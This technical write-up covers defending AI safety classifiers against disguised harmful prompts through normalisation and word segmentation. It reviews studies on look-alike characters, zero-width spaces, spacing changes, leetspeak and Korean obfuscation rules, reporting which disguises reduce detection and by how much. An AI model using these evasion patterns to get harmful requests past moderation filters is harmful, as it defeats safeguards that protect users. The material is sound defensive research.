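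Cleaning web pages and other outside material before they reach the model does little harm, because the user did not write them and rarely needs their invisible characters preserved. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Unicode normalisation made attacks through retrieved pages less successful and added less than 0.5% to the response time. Broader cleaning of the pages worked better, and combining all the defences worked best.

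### Repairing the training data

Normalising the training data as well can backfire, as it did for the detector of machine-written text built by Mady and colleagues. They trained it on original or normalised text, then tested each version with and without normalisation. The figures show the share of machine-written texts detected when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human ones:

| Training text | Text in use | Detected |
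|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 93.8% |
| Original | Normalised | 96.6% |
| Normalised | Original | 79.5% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% |

Normalising the text that the classifier received in use improved detection for both versions. Normalising the training text made detection worse for both, because it turned disguised examples into duplicates, which the researchers' software discarded. This removed three disguises from the training data: look-alike characters, zero-width spaces and altered spacing.

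When inputs were not normalised before classification, the classifier trained on original text detected 85.8% of texts with look-alike characters and 73.8% of those with zero-width spaces. The classifier trained on normalised text detected 11.1% and 1.1%. Normalising the inputs removed almost all of this difference.

Normalisation helped with only these two of the twelve kinds of altered text in the test, and it made almost no difference on collections without such characters. Some of the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance, because the team trained each version only once. When they retrained one version from three random starting points, detection varied by more than ten percentage points. The drop to 79.5% is too large to dismiss, but the difference between 94.5% and 96.6% is less certain.

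Safety classification depends more on meaning than style, so the size of the effect could differ. Disguised training examples are still worth keeping because no repair method recovers all disguised text. Developers could add repaired copies to the original examples, so that the classifier also learns from typical repair errors, such as a word split in the wrong place.

### The cost of false positives in a million prompts

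Even a small error rate becomes expensive when disguised harmful requests are rare. Consider a million prompts, with these assumptions:

- One prompt in 10,000 is a disguised harmful request, which makes 100.
- The classifier catches 40 of them without repair, and 80 if the program repairs every prompt.
- Repairing every prompt causes new false positives on 0.1% of harmless prompts.
- A trigger selects 90% of the disguised harmful requests and 1% of harmless prompts. The selected harmless prompts contain unusual text, so the repair causes a false positive on 1% of them.

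| | Repair every prompt | Repair only triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts repaired | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| New false positives | 1,000 | 100 |
| Additional harmful requests caught | 40 | 36 |
| New false positives per additional catch | 25 | 2.8 |

Compared with repairing every prompt, the trigger catches four fewer harmful prompts but produces 900 fewer false positives. With Anthropic's rate of wrongful refusals as the baseline, the trigger would raise the rate by a fifth, whereas repairing every prompt would triple it.

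Both ratios depend heavily on how rare the disguised requests are. If they make up one in 100,000 prompts, the ratios become ten times worse, at 250 and 28 false positives for each disguised request caught. An operator should therefore measure the repair on real traffic, because almost any filter looks precise on a test set where half the prompts are harmful.

Górski and colleagues tested HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish classifier, on a set of texts that was 43.7% harmful. It had the best F1 of the systems they compared, at 0.816. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful texts flagged). They contrast this with earlier results on real user prompts, only a few percent of which were harmful, where 31.6% of the classifier's flags were correct. For another system the figure was 11.4%, although each was judged by its own definition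 of harm.

The burden of flagging inputs also depends on what happens to them afterwards. In one configuration of the filter that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited, the false-positive rate was 1.51% counting only blocked inputs, and 11.70% counting inputs sent for human review as well. That configuration sent 68.5% of all test inputs, including harmful ones, to a person. Sending an input to human review whenever two scores disagree could create the same heavy workload.

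### The Scunthorpe problem

Some false positives come from harmless words that contain a flagged string. In April 1996, the profanity filter of AOL, an American internet provider, prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. This kind of error is now called the Scunthorpe problem.

A filter that matches only whole words will miss a flagged word in run-together text. Searching inside longer strings catches that word but also flags harmless words that contain it, which is known as the Scunthorpe problem. Segmentation can avoid both errors by splitting the text into words before the filter looks for whole-word matches.

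For example, a string search finds "rapist" inside "therapist", but a segmenter compares the whole word with "the rapist". The extra word "the" divides the split's score by about 44, so the split scores higher only if "rapist" is more than 44 times as common as "therapist". That is very unlikely, so the segmenter keeps the word whole, and it can do so even within a longer string such as "findatherapist".

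Segmentation can also give the classifier a violent word that the user never typed. If a program removes all the spaces from "my uncle took ill", the end becomes "tookill". "Too" is a much more common word than "took", so the segmenter may well choose "too kill". The penalty for removing typed spaces prevents this, since the segmenter would choose "too kill" only if it were at least 1,000 times more probable than "took ill". A program that repairs only suspicious spans would leave the sentence unchanged.

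Keeping several possible splits carries a similar risk. If the filter also classifies the second-best reading of "therapist" and uses the highest classifier score, "the rapist" can trigger a flag even though the segmenter correctly ranked it below "therapist". It helps to discard any reading that is less than a tenth as probable as the best one. This drops "the rapist" but keeps "the sea" as an alternative to "these a".

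## Words missing from the dictionary and languages other than English

Whether a request is harmful often depends on one unusual noun, as in "Where can I buy ___ without a prescription?" That noun is likely to be a drug name, a chemical term or recent slang, which are also the words a segmenter's word list is most likely to lack. Norvig's counts come from web pages collected by 2006, so they miss any medicine named since then.

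### Three ways to lose an unknown word

The segmenter can break an out-of-vocabulary word into short known words, merge it with a neighbour, or leave a whole phrase unsplit. The examples below use single-word scoring, under which an unlisted string scores about −11 minus its length in characters. They assume the word table has no entries containing digits.

| Joined text | Intended words | Likely result |
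|---|---|---|
| ozempicpills | ozempic pills | oz em pic pills |
| cheaprtx5090fan | cheap rtx5090 fan | cheap rtx5090fan |
| iloveu4eva | i love u 4 eva | iloveu4eva |

Ozempic, a diabetes drug approved in 2017, scores −18.0 as an unlisted seven-letter string. "Oz", "em" and "pic" together score higher if their frequencies average more than one in a million words, which they surely do.

The segmenter breaks up most short unlisted words like this. The rarest entries in Norvig's table score −7.9, so any two listed words score at least −15.8 together. An unlisted string of five letters scores −16.0, and longer ones score lower, so the segmenter always breaks up an unlisted string of five or more letters if two listed words can cover it. Because the table lists all two-letter strings and most three-letter ones, the segmenter would break up more than nine in ten random five-letter strings.

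The RTX 5090, a graphics card, has the opposite problem. Each character added to an unlisted string lowers its score by only one, so an adjacent three-letter word stays separate only if it makes up more than one word in 1,000. "Fan" is much rarer than that, so the segmenter joins it to the product name. "Cheap" stays separate because the threshold for a five-letter word is only one in 100,000, which it easily exceeds.

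The third example, "iloveu4eva", comes from *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation* (Maddela, Xu and Preoţiuc-Pietro, 2019). The whole string scores −21.0. Separating "i" and "love" leaves "u4eva", which is not in the dictionary and scores −16.0. For this split to score higher than the whole string, "i" and "love" together would have to score above −5.0, but they would reach only −5.7 even if they were as common as "on" and "online".

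A segmenter can also attach letters from neighbouring words to an unknown name, or split letters off the name and attach them to its neighbours. Maddela and colleagues give the example "songsonghaddafisitunes", meaning "songs on Ghaddafi's iTunes". One candidate split, "songs on ghaddafisi tunes", adds the "i" of "iTunes" to the name. Another, "song song haddafis i tunes", moves the name's first letter to the preceding word.

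Unknown words can also cause damage in correctly spaced prompts. If the filter runs the segmenter on every string missing from the dictionary, it will run it on "Ozempic" in "Does Ozempic need a fridge?" Requiring the split to score much higher than the original doesn't help, because "oz em pic" scores 1,000 times higher even if each piece makes up only one word in 100,000. The filter could reject splits whose pieces average fewer than four letters, but it would then also reject "i am at home". Classifying the original prompt as well as the split version limits the damage here. It helps less with "ozempicpills", because neither version contains the drug's name as a separate word.

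### Adding specialist words

The obvious remedy is to add drug names, chemical terms and slang to the word list. An entry for "ozempic" with a probability of one in a million scores −6, much higher than the score for the three fragments. Long, distinctive names like this are fairly safe to add because they rarely occur by accident inside other text.

Short entries cause more false matches. "ASA" is a medical abbreviation for aspirin, but the same letters spell "as a", which scores about −4.7 in Norvig's table. If an operator gives "asa" a probability of one in 10,000, it scores −4, and "usedasatable" becomes "used asa table". At one in a million, it scores −6, and the segmenter splits it into "as a" even when the writer meant aspirin. No single value works for both cases, so the segmenter needs word pairs or other context to tell them apart.

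A false match can give the classifier a drug name that the user never typed, and a longer list makes false matches more likely. Slang terms are especially prone to this because they are often short. When slang gives an ordinary word a new meaning, the word is already in the segmenter's dictionary, but the classifier still has to recognize the new meaning.

Using specialist lists as evidence for a split is safer than adding their entries to the word table. Maddela and colleagues trained a small neural network to compare candidate splits in pairs. Its inputs include the share of a candidate's words found in an English dictionary or in Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, and whether the candidate is the title of a Wikipedia article. A match in a list can therefore raise a candidate's rank without deciding the result.

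A program can also identify an unknown word from the known words on either side of it. Bansal, Bansal and Varma (2015), in *Towards Deep Semantic Analysis of Hashtags*, give the example "followUCBleague". Since "follow" and "league" are both words, "UCB" is probably a word or abbreviation too. Their program tries every stretch of two to six letters as a possible unknown word, scores it partly by how common words of that length are, and splits the text on each side in the usual way. The six-letter limit covers most words in tweets but excludes seven-letter names such as "ozempic".

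Bansal and colleagues also use the rest of the message to choose between splits, such as "not a con" and "nota con" for "notacon". Their complete system split 91.4% of artificial hashtags correctly, compared with 80.2% for Microsoft's Word Breaker, which uses only the joined string. Capital letters also helped, so the improvement isn't due to context alone. A safety filter could use the surrounding prompt in the same way, unless the whole prompt is run together.

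### What hashtags show about unfamiliar words

Hashtags are a useful test of word segmentation because they run words together and mix names, slang, odd spellings and several languages. But people who write hashtags are not usually trying to evade a filter, so the results are weak evidence of how well segmentation recovers deliberately disguised text.

#### Too many splits or too few

Maddela and colleagues collected 12,594 English hashtags, 47% of which were single words. They compared two ways of smoothing the probabilities of rare or unseen words. The table shows how often the first choice was correct on their development data:

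| Smoothing | Single words | Several words |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 95.4% | 56.0% |
| Good-Turing | 91.4% | 85.9% |

Kneser-Ney smoothing assigns rare words a higher probability, so it keeps names intact but leaves many phrases unsplit. Good-Turing smoothing favours known words, so it splits phrases but breaks up more names. Any penalty for unknown words involves this trade-off.

To address this, the researchers first estimated whether a hashtag contained one word or several, then weighted the two sets of probabilities accordingly. The system scored 92.4% on 9,447 test hashtags, against an estimated human score of 98.6%. A word list also doesn't necessarily go out of date quickly. The system took its word probabilities from 2010 tweets, yet it correctly split 94.6% of a sample of 500 hashtags from 2019.

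Better hashtag splits modestly helped a classifier label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. On the 3,384 tweets whose hashtags the system split, average recall rose from 62.3% to 64.3%, but overall accuracy stayed at 58.6%.

#### Names and romanised Hindi

Kodali, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2022), in *HashSet*, argued that earlier test sets were too easy. They collected hashtags from tweets, mainly from Indian cities and an Indian election, and had people split 1,901 whose capitals didn't mark the word boundaries. Of these, 74.4% contained names and 12.4% contained non-English words, mostly Hindi in Latin letters. A second part of HashSet contains 332,166 hashtags that a program split at the capitals.

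The team tested two systems on the hand-split hashtags and on BOUN, an older test set:

| System | BOUN, first choice | HashSet, first choice | HashSet, among ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddela and colleagues | 81.6% | 41.9% | 47.7% |
| Hashformers | 83.7% | 56.7% | 94.4% |

Hashformers usually found the correct split but often didn't rank it first, which supports keeping several candidates. The other system's low score should be treated with some caution. When annotators labeled the 1,901 hashtags with the help of its ten suggestions for each, the correct split was missing for only 447. In the later test, it was missing for about 994, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

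Kodali and colleagues attribute most errors to names, because about 77% of the hashtags that each system missed contained one. But names appeared in almost as large a share of the whole set. Their percentages imply that Hashformers left the correct split out of its ten choices for 5.9% of hashtags with names and 4.9% of those without. The corresponding rates were 15% for hashtags with non-English words and 4.3% for the rest. Romanised Hindi therefore seems to have been a much bigger problem for Hashformers than names.

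Capitals helped Hashformers split hashtags. On 20,000 hashtags from the automatically split part, it got 72.5% right with the original capitals and 47.4% in lower case.

#### One pair of models for each language

*Zero-Shot Hashtag Segmentation for Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (Rodrigues, Inuzuka and colleagues, 2021) introduces Hashformers. The method is "zero-shot" because the team did not train its language models on hashtags. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scores possible splits. BERT, which predicts missing words, then rescores the best candidates, and a formula decides whether to swap the top two.

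The system reached 93.4% on BOUN, slightly above the previous best of 92.9%, though Kodali and colleagues got only 83.7% when they reran it. GPT-2 alone ranked the correct split first 85.2% of the time and in the top two 97.0%. Always letting BERT choose between its top two splits lowered accuracy to 62.3%, so BERT was useful only with carefully chosen weights.

Rodrigues and colleagues then segmented hashtags in five languages, using a separate GPT-2 and BERT for each. They translated the tweets into English and classified them as positive or negative. These are the best F1 scores with and without segmentation:

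| Language | Translation only | With segmented hashtags |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 73.1 | 76.4 |
| German | 83.1 | 84.1 |
| Italian | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Spanish | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Hindi | 56.0 | 54.3 |

The Hindi classifier was hardly better than guessing, so its result is weak evidence about segmentation. In the other languages, the effect ranged from a small loss to a gain of about three points. The researchers also knew each tweet's language in advance, but a safety filter may not have that information.

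### Languages without spaces

Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers do not normally put spaces between words. A Chinese safety classifier has therefore learned from unspaced text, and missing spaces can't disguise a request. If somebody adds spaces between the characters, deleting them usually restores the normal form without word segmentation. A filter needs segmentation mainly when it looks words up in a list.

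Finding the words is harder in Chinese than in English because almost every sentence contains many possible boundaries. *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 武汉市长, "the mayor of Wuhan". A segmenter that uses only word frequencies may divide it into 武汉市 ("Wuhan city") and 长 ("long") instead of 武汉 ("Wuhan") and 市长 ("mayor"). The correct division can also depend on convention. Rodrigues and colleagues excluded Chinese because it has no standard spacing to restore, so every test set has to define its own word boundaries.

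Large language models can help by building the word list. Zhang, He and colleagues first had a model split sample sentences. They ranked the resulting words by how much more often each occurred than its parts would by chance, and discarded the weakest. A fast dictionary search then used the remaining words and their counts. It scored each word relative to others with the same beginning, which helps with cases like the mayor of Wuhan. The table gives F1 scores for one test set in each language:

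| Method | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B splits directly | 84.2 | 52.7 | 36.8 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 splits directly | 75.0 | 79.7 | 44.9 | 76.3 |
| Word list built with Qwen1.5-72B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 58.9 | 68.9 |

Qwen1.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and current ones would probably do better. The design suits a filter because the slow model runs only when the operator updates the word list. Updates could add recent slang without anyone collecting it by hand, although the model can also produce words that don't exist.

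Disguised or informal spelling makes word segmentation harder because the program has to find the word boundaries and correct the words at the same time. *Comprehensive Evaluation on Lexical Normalization* (Higashiyama and Utiyama, 2025) gives the example of the Japanese sentence ついったみてる ("looking at Twitter"). The program has to recognise that the first four characters are an informal spelling of ツイッター ("Twitter") and leave the rest unchanged.

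One model, a large version of BERT trained on part of a collection of 21,402 Japanese sentences, had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.57, so about three-quarters of its corrections were right but it missed over two-fifths of the informal words. Results were worst on text with many informal words missing from the training data. Filters encounter such text when new slang appears.

For a language without a suitable segmenter, *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) suggests using the default word-boundary rules in the Unicode standard. These rules work across many scripts without a separate model for each language. They can divide text into manageable pieces but can't recover a misspelled word.

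### Legitimate compounds in German and Dutch

German and Dutch writers routinely join nouns, as in the German "Arbeitstag" ("working day"), so a missing space doesn't suggest disguise. Krotova, Aksenov and Artemova (2020), in *A Joint Approach to Compound Splitting and Idiomatic Compound Detection*, cite a count in which compounds made up 47% of the distinct words in a collection of German news, and 83% of these compounds appeared five times or fewer. Dictionaries are likely to omit many such rare words, so a filter that segments every unlisted string would often run on ordinary German.

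The parts of a compound may also change when they join. "Arbeitszeit" (working time) adds an "s" between "Arbeit" and "Zeit". "Bücherregal" (bookshelf) begins with "Bücher", the plural of "Buch", while "Kirchhof" (churchyard) drops the final "e" of "Kirche". A simple segmenter may treat the extra "s" as a separate word or fail to recognise "Kirch". Krotova and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn these patterns from German compounds with known splits.

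Some compounds lose their meaning when split. The German "Schildkröte" means turtle, but its parts mean "shield" and "toad". The Dutch "huisdeur" combines "house" and "door" but refers only to the front door. Krotova and colleagues added a second classifier that tries to identify these compounds by comparing their meanings with those of their parts.

A filter doesn't need to split most compounds, because a German classifier has learned from text that contains them. The filter can instead look for joined strings containing articles, pronouns or verb forms that rarely occur inside a noun. "Woistderbahnhof" contains "ist" ("is") and "der" ("the"), so it is probably the question "Wo ist der Bahnhof?" ("Where is the station?"). "Bahnhof" is a compound, and the filter should leave it whole.

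### Mixed languages and the problem of identifying them

A segmenter needs a word list for the right language. Filters usually identify a language from its words and letter sequences, but removing spaces or changing letters damages both. The filter then has to repair the text before it can identify the language, and it needs the right word list to make the repair.

The language is harder to identify when the string is short. A program using an Italian word list splits "nonesiste" into "non esiste" ("it doesn't exist"), but with an English list it may take "none" as the first word and leave "siste", which isn't an English word. Letter repair also depends on the language, because a program shouldn't convert a Cyrillic letter to Latin if the writer meant a Russian word.

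One way around the problem is to try several languages and compare the complete results:

```
score = log P(language) + log P(words | language)
```

The filter can estimate the first term from the rest of the prompt. If the rest is in Italian, the Italian reading of "nonesiste" gets a higher starting score. When the whole prompt is disguised, the filter has to use the languages common among its users, or keep the best reading from each language. The word lists also need comparable counts and penalties for unknown words. Otherwise, the filter will too often choose the language with the mildest penalty.

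Some text mixes languages. The hashtag "#sabkasaath", from Kodali and colleagues, is Hindi written in Latin letters, and people often mix such phrases with English. A segmenter can allow each word to come from either language's word list, with a penalty for switching languages. But the second list adds many short words, which produce more accidental matches. Romanised Hindi also has no single standard spelling, so its list needs several spellings of many words.

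Language identification works well on normal sentences. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025) provides more than 376,000 expert labels for mixed Hindi and English in both scripts, and models trained on it reached an F1 of 98.77 in identifying a sentence's main language. The spacing and spelling in that text were largely intact, so the result doesn't resolve the circular problem with disguised strings.

Supporting many languages is laborious even when the text isn't disguised. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026) describes a system for finding names in more than 100 languages. Its developers left out word segmentation because maintaining a model for each language would take too much manual work, even though leaving it out made training harder. A safety team could reasonably limit its support to the languages in which it has found disguised requests.

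### KOTOX and the limits of segmentation in Korean

Korean uses spaces, but their placement is flexible, and readers can often understand a sentence with misplaced spaces. Its alphabet, Hangeul, groups the consonants and vowels of each syllable into a block. Writers can therefore change part of a syllable, replace a whole block with a look-alike, or rearrange syllables.

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects real examples of disguised Korean and groups them into five classes containing 17 rules. Only one rule, adding or removing spaces, corresponds directly to word segmentation.

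| Class of disguise | English equivalent | Can a segmenter reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "krazy kat" for "crazy cat" | No, it needs pronunciation rules |
| Appearance | "ch3ap" for "cheap" | Not alone, but look-alike tables can help |
| Other languages or scripts | "see you mañana" | No, it needs translation or transcription |
| Word structure | "dir ty" for "dirty", or "fnuny" for "funny" | It can repair spacing but not reordered letters |
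| Added symbols | Hearts and brackets around words | Not alone, but a program can delete most symbols |

Writers can visually disguise a whole Korean word by rotating it 180 degrees and typing characters that resemble the result. Other disguises have several possible originals. For example, adding a vowel can turn several different spellings into the same syllable.

To build the KOTOX dataset, the team reviewed 7,555 pairs of toxic and neutral Korean sentences and kept 2,294. They disguised each remaining pair three times, using two, three and then four rules. They split the resulting 6,882 pairs into 5,505 for training, 687 for development and 690 for testing.

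The researchers trained three toxicity classifiers on the original sentences, the disguised ones, or both. The figures are F1 scores:

| Classifier | Training sentences | Original test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | Original | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| XLM-R | Disguised | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| XLM-R | Both | 96.16 | 88.13 |
| RoBERTa | Original | 91.86 | 69.98 |
| RoBERTa | Disguised | 92.02 | 84.97 |
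| RoBERTa | Both | 92.68 | 86.94 |
| HateBERT | Original | 76.69 | 65.88 |
| HateBERT | Disguised | 77.19 | 71.65 |
| HateBERT | Both | 78.44 | 71.32 |

XLM-R, a multilingual model, lost more than 41 points on disguised text when it was trained only on the original sentences. Training on disguised sentences recovered most of the loss and slightly improved its score on ordinary text. The other two classifiers showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

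The exact size of XLM-R's drop is uncertain because the paper reports a standard deviation of 47.56 across three runs for the score of 95.06, which is impossible for F1 scores with that average. One run may have failed, or the table may contain an error. The results after training on disguised text are much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for the score of 89.57.

These tests also used the same 17 rules as the training data, so they don't show how well the classifiers would handle a new disguise. But training covers all five classes and a segmenter addresses only part of one, so for a Korean service, disguised training examples probably deserve priority over a better segmenter.

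#### Recovering the original Korean

Lee, Kim and colleagues also tested whether language models could restore neutral sentences. They scored the results with chrF, which measures shared character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Three native speakers averaged 82.1 on 500 examples. On the test set, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 52.6 when given five worked examples, and a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task scored 36.3. The disguises therefore preserved most of the meaning for people, but these models had difficulty recovering the wording.

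Spacing changes were among the easiest to repair. Qwen2.5 scored 48.9 on them, compared with 37.4 on reordered syllables and 34.9 on added vowels. Each sentence combined at least two rules, so these scores also reflect the other changes. Spacing repairs failed mainly when all the spaces were missing and the model put them back in the wrong places.

The errors are hard for a filter to detect because they look like good repairs. Disguised characters survived in only about 1% of the outputs. When the model couldn't recover a word, it usually wrote fluent Korean with a different meaning. In one case, it changed a disguised form of "Netflix" into the Korean for "inside". A check for unusual characters or unlisted words would miss this mistake, so the classifier should receive such repairs only in addition to the original text.

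Disguises that are easy to remove can also make text hard to classify. HateBERT made its most errors, 36%, on sentences with added symbols, even after training on disguised text. Yet Qwen2.5 removed the symbols almost perfectly, failing mainly where they split a word. Deleting such symbols before classification is therefore an easy step to try.

Real examples were harder still. On 144 disguised reviews from travel and map websites, the trained Qwen2.5 scored 22.0, compared with 36.3 on KOTOX.

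### Why characters per token misjudges Chinese and Arabic

The characters-per-token test, which flags text that a tokeniser cuts into unusually short pieces, depends on the length of English words. A Chinese character carries much more meaning than an English letter. The greeting 你好吗 ("how are you?") has three characters, so even if a tokeniser used only one token for every two characters, the result would be about 2, below all the English thresholds. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the test became much worse at separating disguised prompts from normal text when they included Chinese and Arabic.

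Their remedy uses a second tokeniser, the one from GPT-2, whose training text was almost entirely English. It often divides a Chinese character into fragments of the bytes that encode it. Decoding a fragment by itself still produces at least one character, usually a meaningless substitute. The total length of the separately decoded tokens is therefore greater than the length of the original text:

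```
ratio = total length of separately decoded tokens / length of text
```

GPT-2 splits the three characters of 你好吗 into six tokens. Decoded separately, each token produces at least one character, so the ratio of decoded to original characters is at least 6 / 3 = 2. English, leetspeak and Base64 have a ratio of 1 because GPT-2 doesn't split their letters, digits and common symbols into byte fragments. The filter can apply the English threshold when the ratio is 1 and treat text with a higher ratio separately.

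Mixed scripts or an emoji can also raise a prompt's ratio above 1, so calculating the ratio for each stretch of text is safer than exempting the whole prompt from the English threshold. However, the ratio only separates normal Chinese or Arabic from disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic, citing a lack of firm evidence that such attacks succeed. A filter for those languages therefore needs its own thresholds and tests.

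## What has been measured on domain names and on harmful text

Researchers have measured how much word segmentation helps detect malicious domain names. There is much less evidence for harmful prompts, and most of it concerns other ways of repairing disguised text.

### Words as evidence about domain names

Wang and Shirley split 291,623 domain names into words. Of these, 261,623 came from phone traffic in September 2014 and 30,000 from DMOZ, a human-edited web directory. They labeled the phone-traffic names using Web of Trust, a service that rated sites from 0 to 100 based on reviews and blacklists, and counted any site below 60 as malicious. They assumed that every name from DMOZ was safe.

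Norvig's segmenter, with word pairs, split the names into a vocabulary of 94,050 words. A logistic regression then estimated how likely each name was to be malicious:

```
P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wk·xk
```

Each x is 1 if the name has a certain feature, such as containing "pills", and 0 otherwise. Each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a starting value. The researchers also penalised large weights during training, which set most of them to exactly zero and so dropped words that did not help the model classify names.

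They compared two versions of the model to isolate the effect of segmentation. The first used the name's length, hyphens, digits, individual letters and ending (such as ".com"), plus a measure of how closely its letter sequence resembled English. The second also used the words that segmentation found in the name.

| Data | Names | Malicious | AUC without words | AUC with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
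| Balanced set | 60,000 | 50% | 0.771 | 0.813 |
| All phone traffic | 261,623 | 14.7% | 0.696 | 0.779 |
| Phone traffic with clear ratings | 80,077 | 24.5% | 0.744 | 0.817 |

AUC again measures how often the model ranks the malicious name above the safe one in a pair. On all phone traffic, the model without words put about 30 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, and adding words reduced this to about 22.

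The plain error rate is less useful when malicious names are rare. On the same traffic, it fell from 13.7% to 12.5%. A program that labeled every name safe would have an error rate of 14.7% and catch no malicious names.

The balanced set is the weakest of the three tests. All its safe names came from DMOZ and all its malicious names from phone traffic, so the model could partly succeed by telling the two sources apart. The ending of the name alone gave an AUC of 0.763 on that set, but only 0.657 and 0.681 on the two sets of phone traffic. Using words improved results more on the phone traffic, where safe and malicious names had the same origin.

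It is less clear that the model needed whole words. The version without them used individual letters but no short sequences such as "pil" and "ill", which might have supplied much of the same information without a segmenter. One advantage of words is that a person can inspect their weights. Shoe brands and the names of basketball players made the model more likely to classify a domain as malicious, while "creek" and "taxidermy" made it more likely to classify a domain as safe. Wang and Shirley expected such words to change as attackers moved to other products, and suggested retraining the model on recent domain names.

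#### Names that malware builds from a word list

Some malware contacts its operator through domain names that change constantly, so blocking one name achieves little. The malware generates the names itself, and the operator registers a few of them in advance. Older generators produced random characters, which are easy to recognise, but newer ones join dictionary words into names like "accelerateaccountant", whose letters look like ordinary English.

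Segmentation is useful for detecting malicious domain names because each malware family has its own word list. Satoh, Fukuda and colleagues (2021), in *A Word-Level Analytical Approach for Identifying Malicious Domain Names*, compared the published lists of two families, with 975 and 1,391 words, and found only 240 words in both. Their method splits each name into words and builds a graph that links words occurring in the same name. A classifier uses the words' positions in the graph to tell generated names from human-created ones. On labelled data, it found 99.77% of the generated names, and 98.69% of its detections were correct.

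*Detection of Algorithmically Generated Malicious Domain Names* (2023) describes a system that combines word features with sequences of one and three characters, because a word list is of little use on random strings. Its accuracy was 96.33% on names made from dictionary words and 98.64% on random-looking names. Word features from the segmentation library Wordninja gave significantly better results than those from WordSegment. Some word-based malware remained difficult to detect. For example, the system caught only 67.20% of the names from the Nymaim family.

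#### Why prompts may benefit less

Wang and Shirley added the segmented words as features to a model that otherwise had little information about what a domain name meant. A safety classifier already gets the words of an ordinary prompt through its tokeniser, so segmentation can add information only when a disguise has hidden them, which happens in a small fraction of traffic.

The domain names also weren't disguised spellings, so the AUC gains of 0.04 to 0.08 don't estimate the gain to expect in prompt filtering. The owner of "cheappillsonline" has to run the words together but wants customers to read them easily. Someone hiding a harmful request can also misspell the words, and can keep changing the disguise until the filter misses it.

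### What HateCheck's spelling tests measure

Röttger and colleagues designed HateCheck to show which kinds of sentence a hate-speech classifier gets wrong, which an overall score doesn't show. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. HateCheck has 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests. They made most of the texts from templates so that each targeted group appears equally often. Five people checked the label of every text.

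Five of the tests alter the spelling or spacing of hateful sentences through swapped letters, dropped letters, missing word boundaries, added spaces and leetspeak. Perspective handled swapped letters best, with 88.7% correct.

Comparing these scores with the results on plainly worded text helps show whether the disguise caused the misses. SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, caught only 22.5% of the sentences with added spaces, but it caught even fewer plainly worded expressions of hatred (7.9%), so restoring the normal spacing would hardly have helped.

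A bigger problem for testing a repair step is that all five tests contain only hateful sentences. A program that flagged every oddly spelled text would get a perfect score, and so would a repair step that turned harmless sentences into hateful ones. To expose these errors, a test must also include harmless sentences with the same alterations.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten more languages, including Polish, and adapts the spelling changes to Arabic and Chinese writing. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), ChatGPT labelled these sentences and the English ones. In English, it correctly flagged 99.3% of sentences with missing word boundaries and all of those with added spaces or leetspeak. Its lowest score for missing word boundaries in any language was 83.5%.

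By 2023, a model of that size had evidently closed most of the reading gap, at least for short sentences with a single alteration. Part of the high score came from ChatGPT's general tendency to flag text. It correctly left only 41.0% of English posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it unflagged, although Perspective scored just 15.6% on the equivalent test.

### A repair step for Polish prompts

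The August 2026 study by Górski and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on harmful prompts. After their classifier, Baszta, did badly on the Polish HateCheck sentences with added spaces, they put a repair step in front of it. The step, which needs no retraining, replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, repairs spacing between characters, shortens repeated characters and reverses leetspeak.

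The repair was tested on 520 harmful Polish prompts, each altered in six ways. The table gives macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the classifier's five categories. The flip rate is the share of the classifier's 2,600 decisions, five per prompt, that differ from those it made on the unaltered prompts.

| Alteration | Macro F1, altered | Macro F1, repaired | Flip rate, altered | Flip rate, repaired |
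|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Macro F1 on the unaltered prompts was 0.496, so the repair recovered about three-quarters of the loss on average. It recovered 87% of the loss for inserted spaces and 69% for leetspeak, but only 54% when several alterations occurred together. The repair does not restore missing accents, because that requires guessing and the classifier handles unaccented text well.

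Combined alterations are probably harder because each step handles only one kind of change and depends on the others having worked. Shill and Nandi also needed a separate step for each kind of altered character. Some changes are easy to reverse. When Shill and Nandi added extra spaces between words, reducing every gap to a single space restored all nine of their detectors to at least 90% of their normal performance.

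The flip rates are probably more reliable than the F1 scores because they compare each prompt with itself. Macro F1 gives all five categories equal weight, however rare they are, and one part of this prompt set contained only four vulgar examples. Górski and colleagues put the uncertainty in macro F1 on these prompts at about ±0.15. Some flips may have corrected mistakes, however, since the classifier made many wrong decisions on the original prompts, where its macro F1 was only 0.496.

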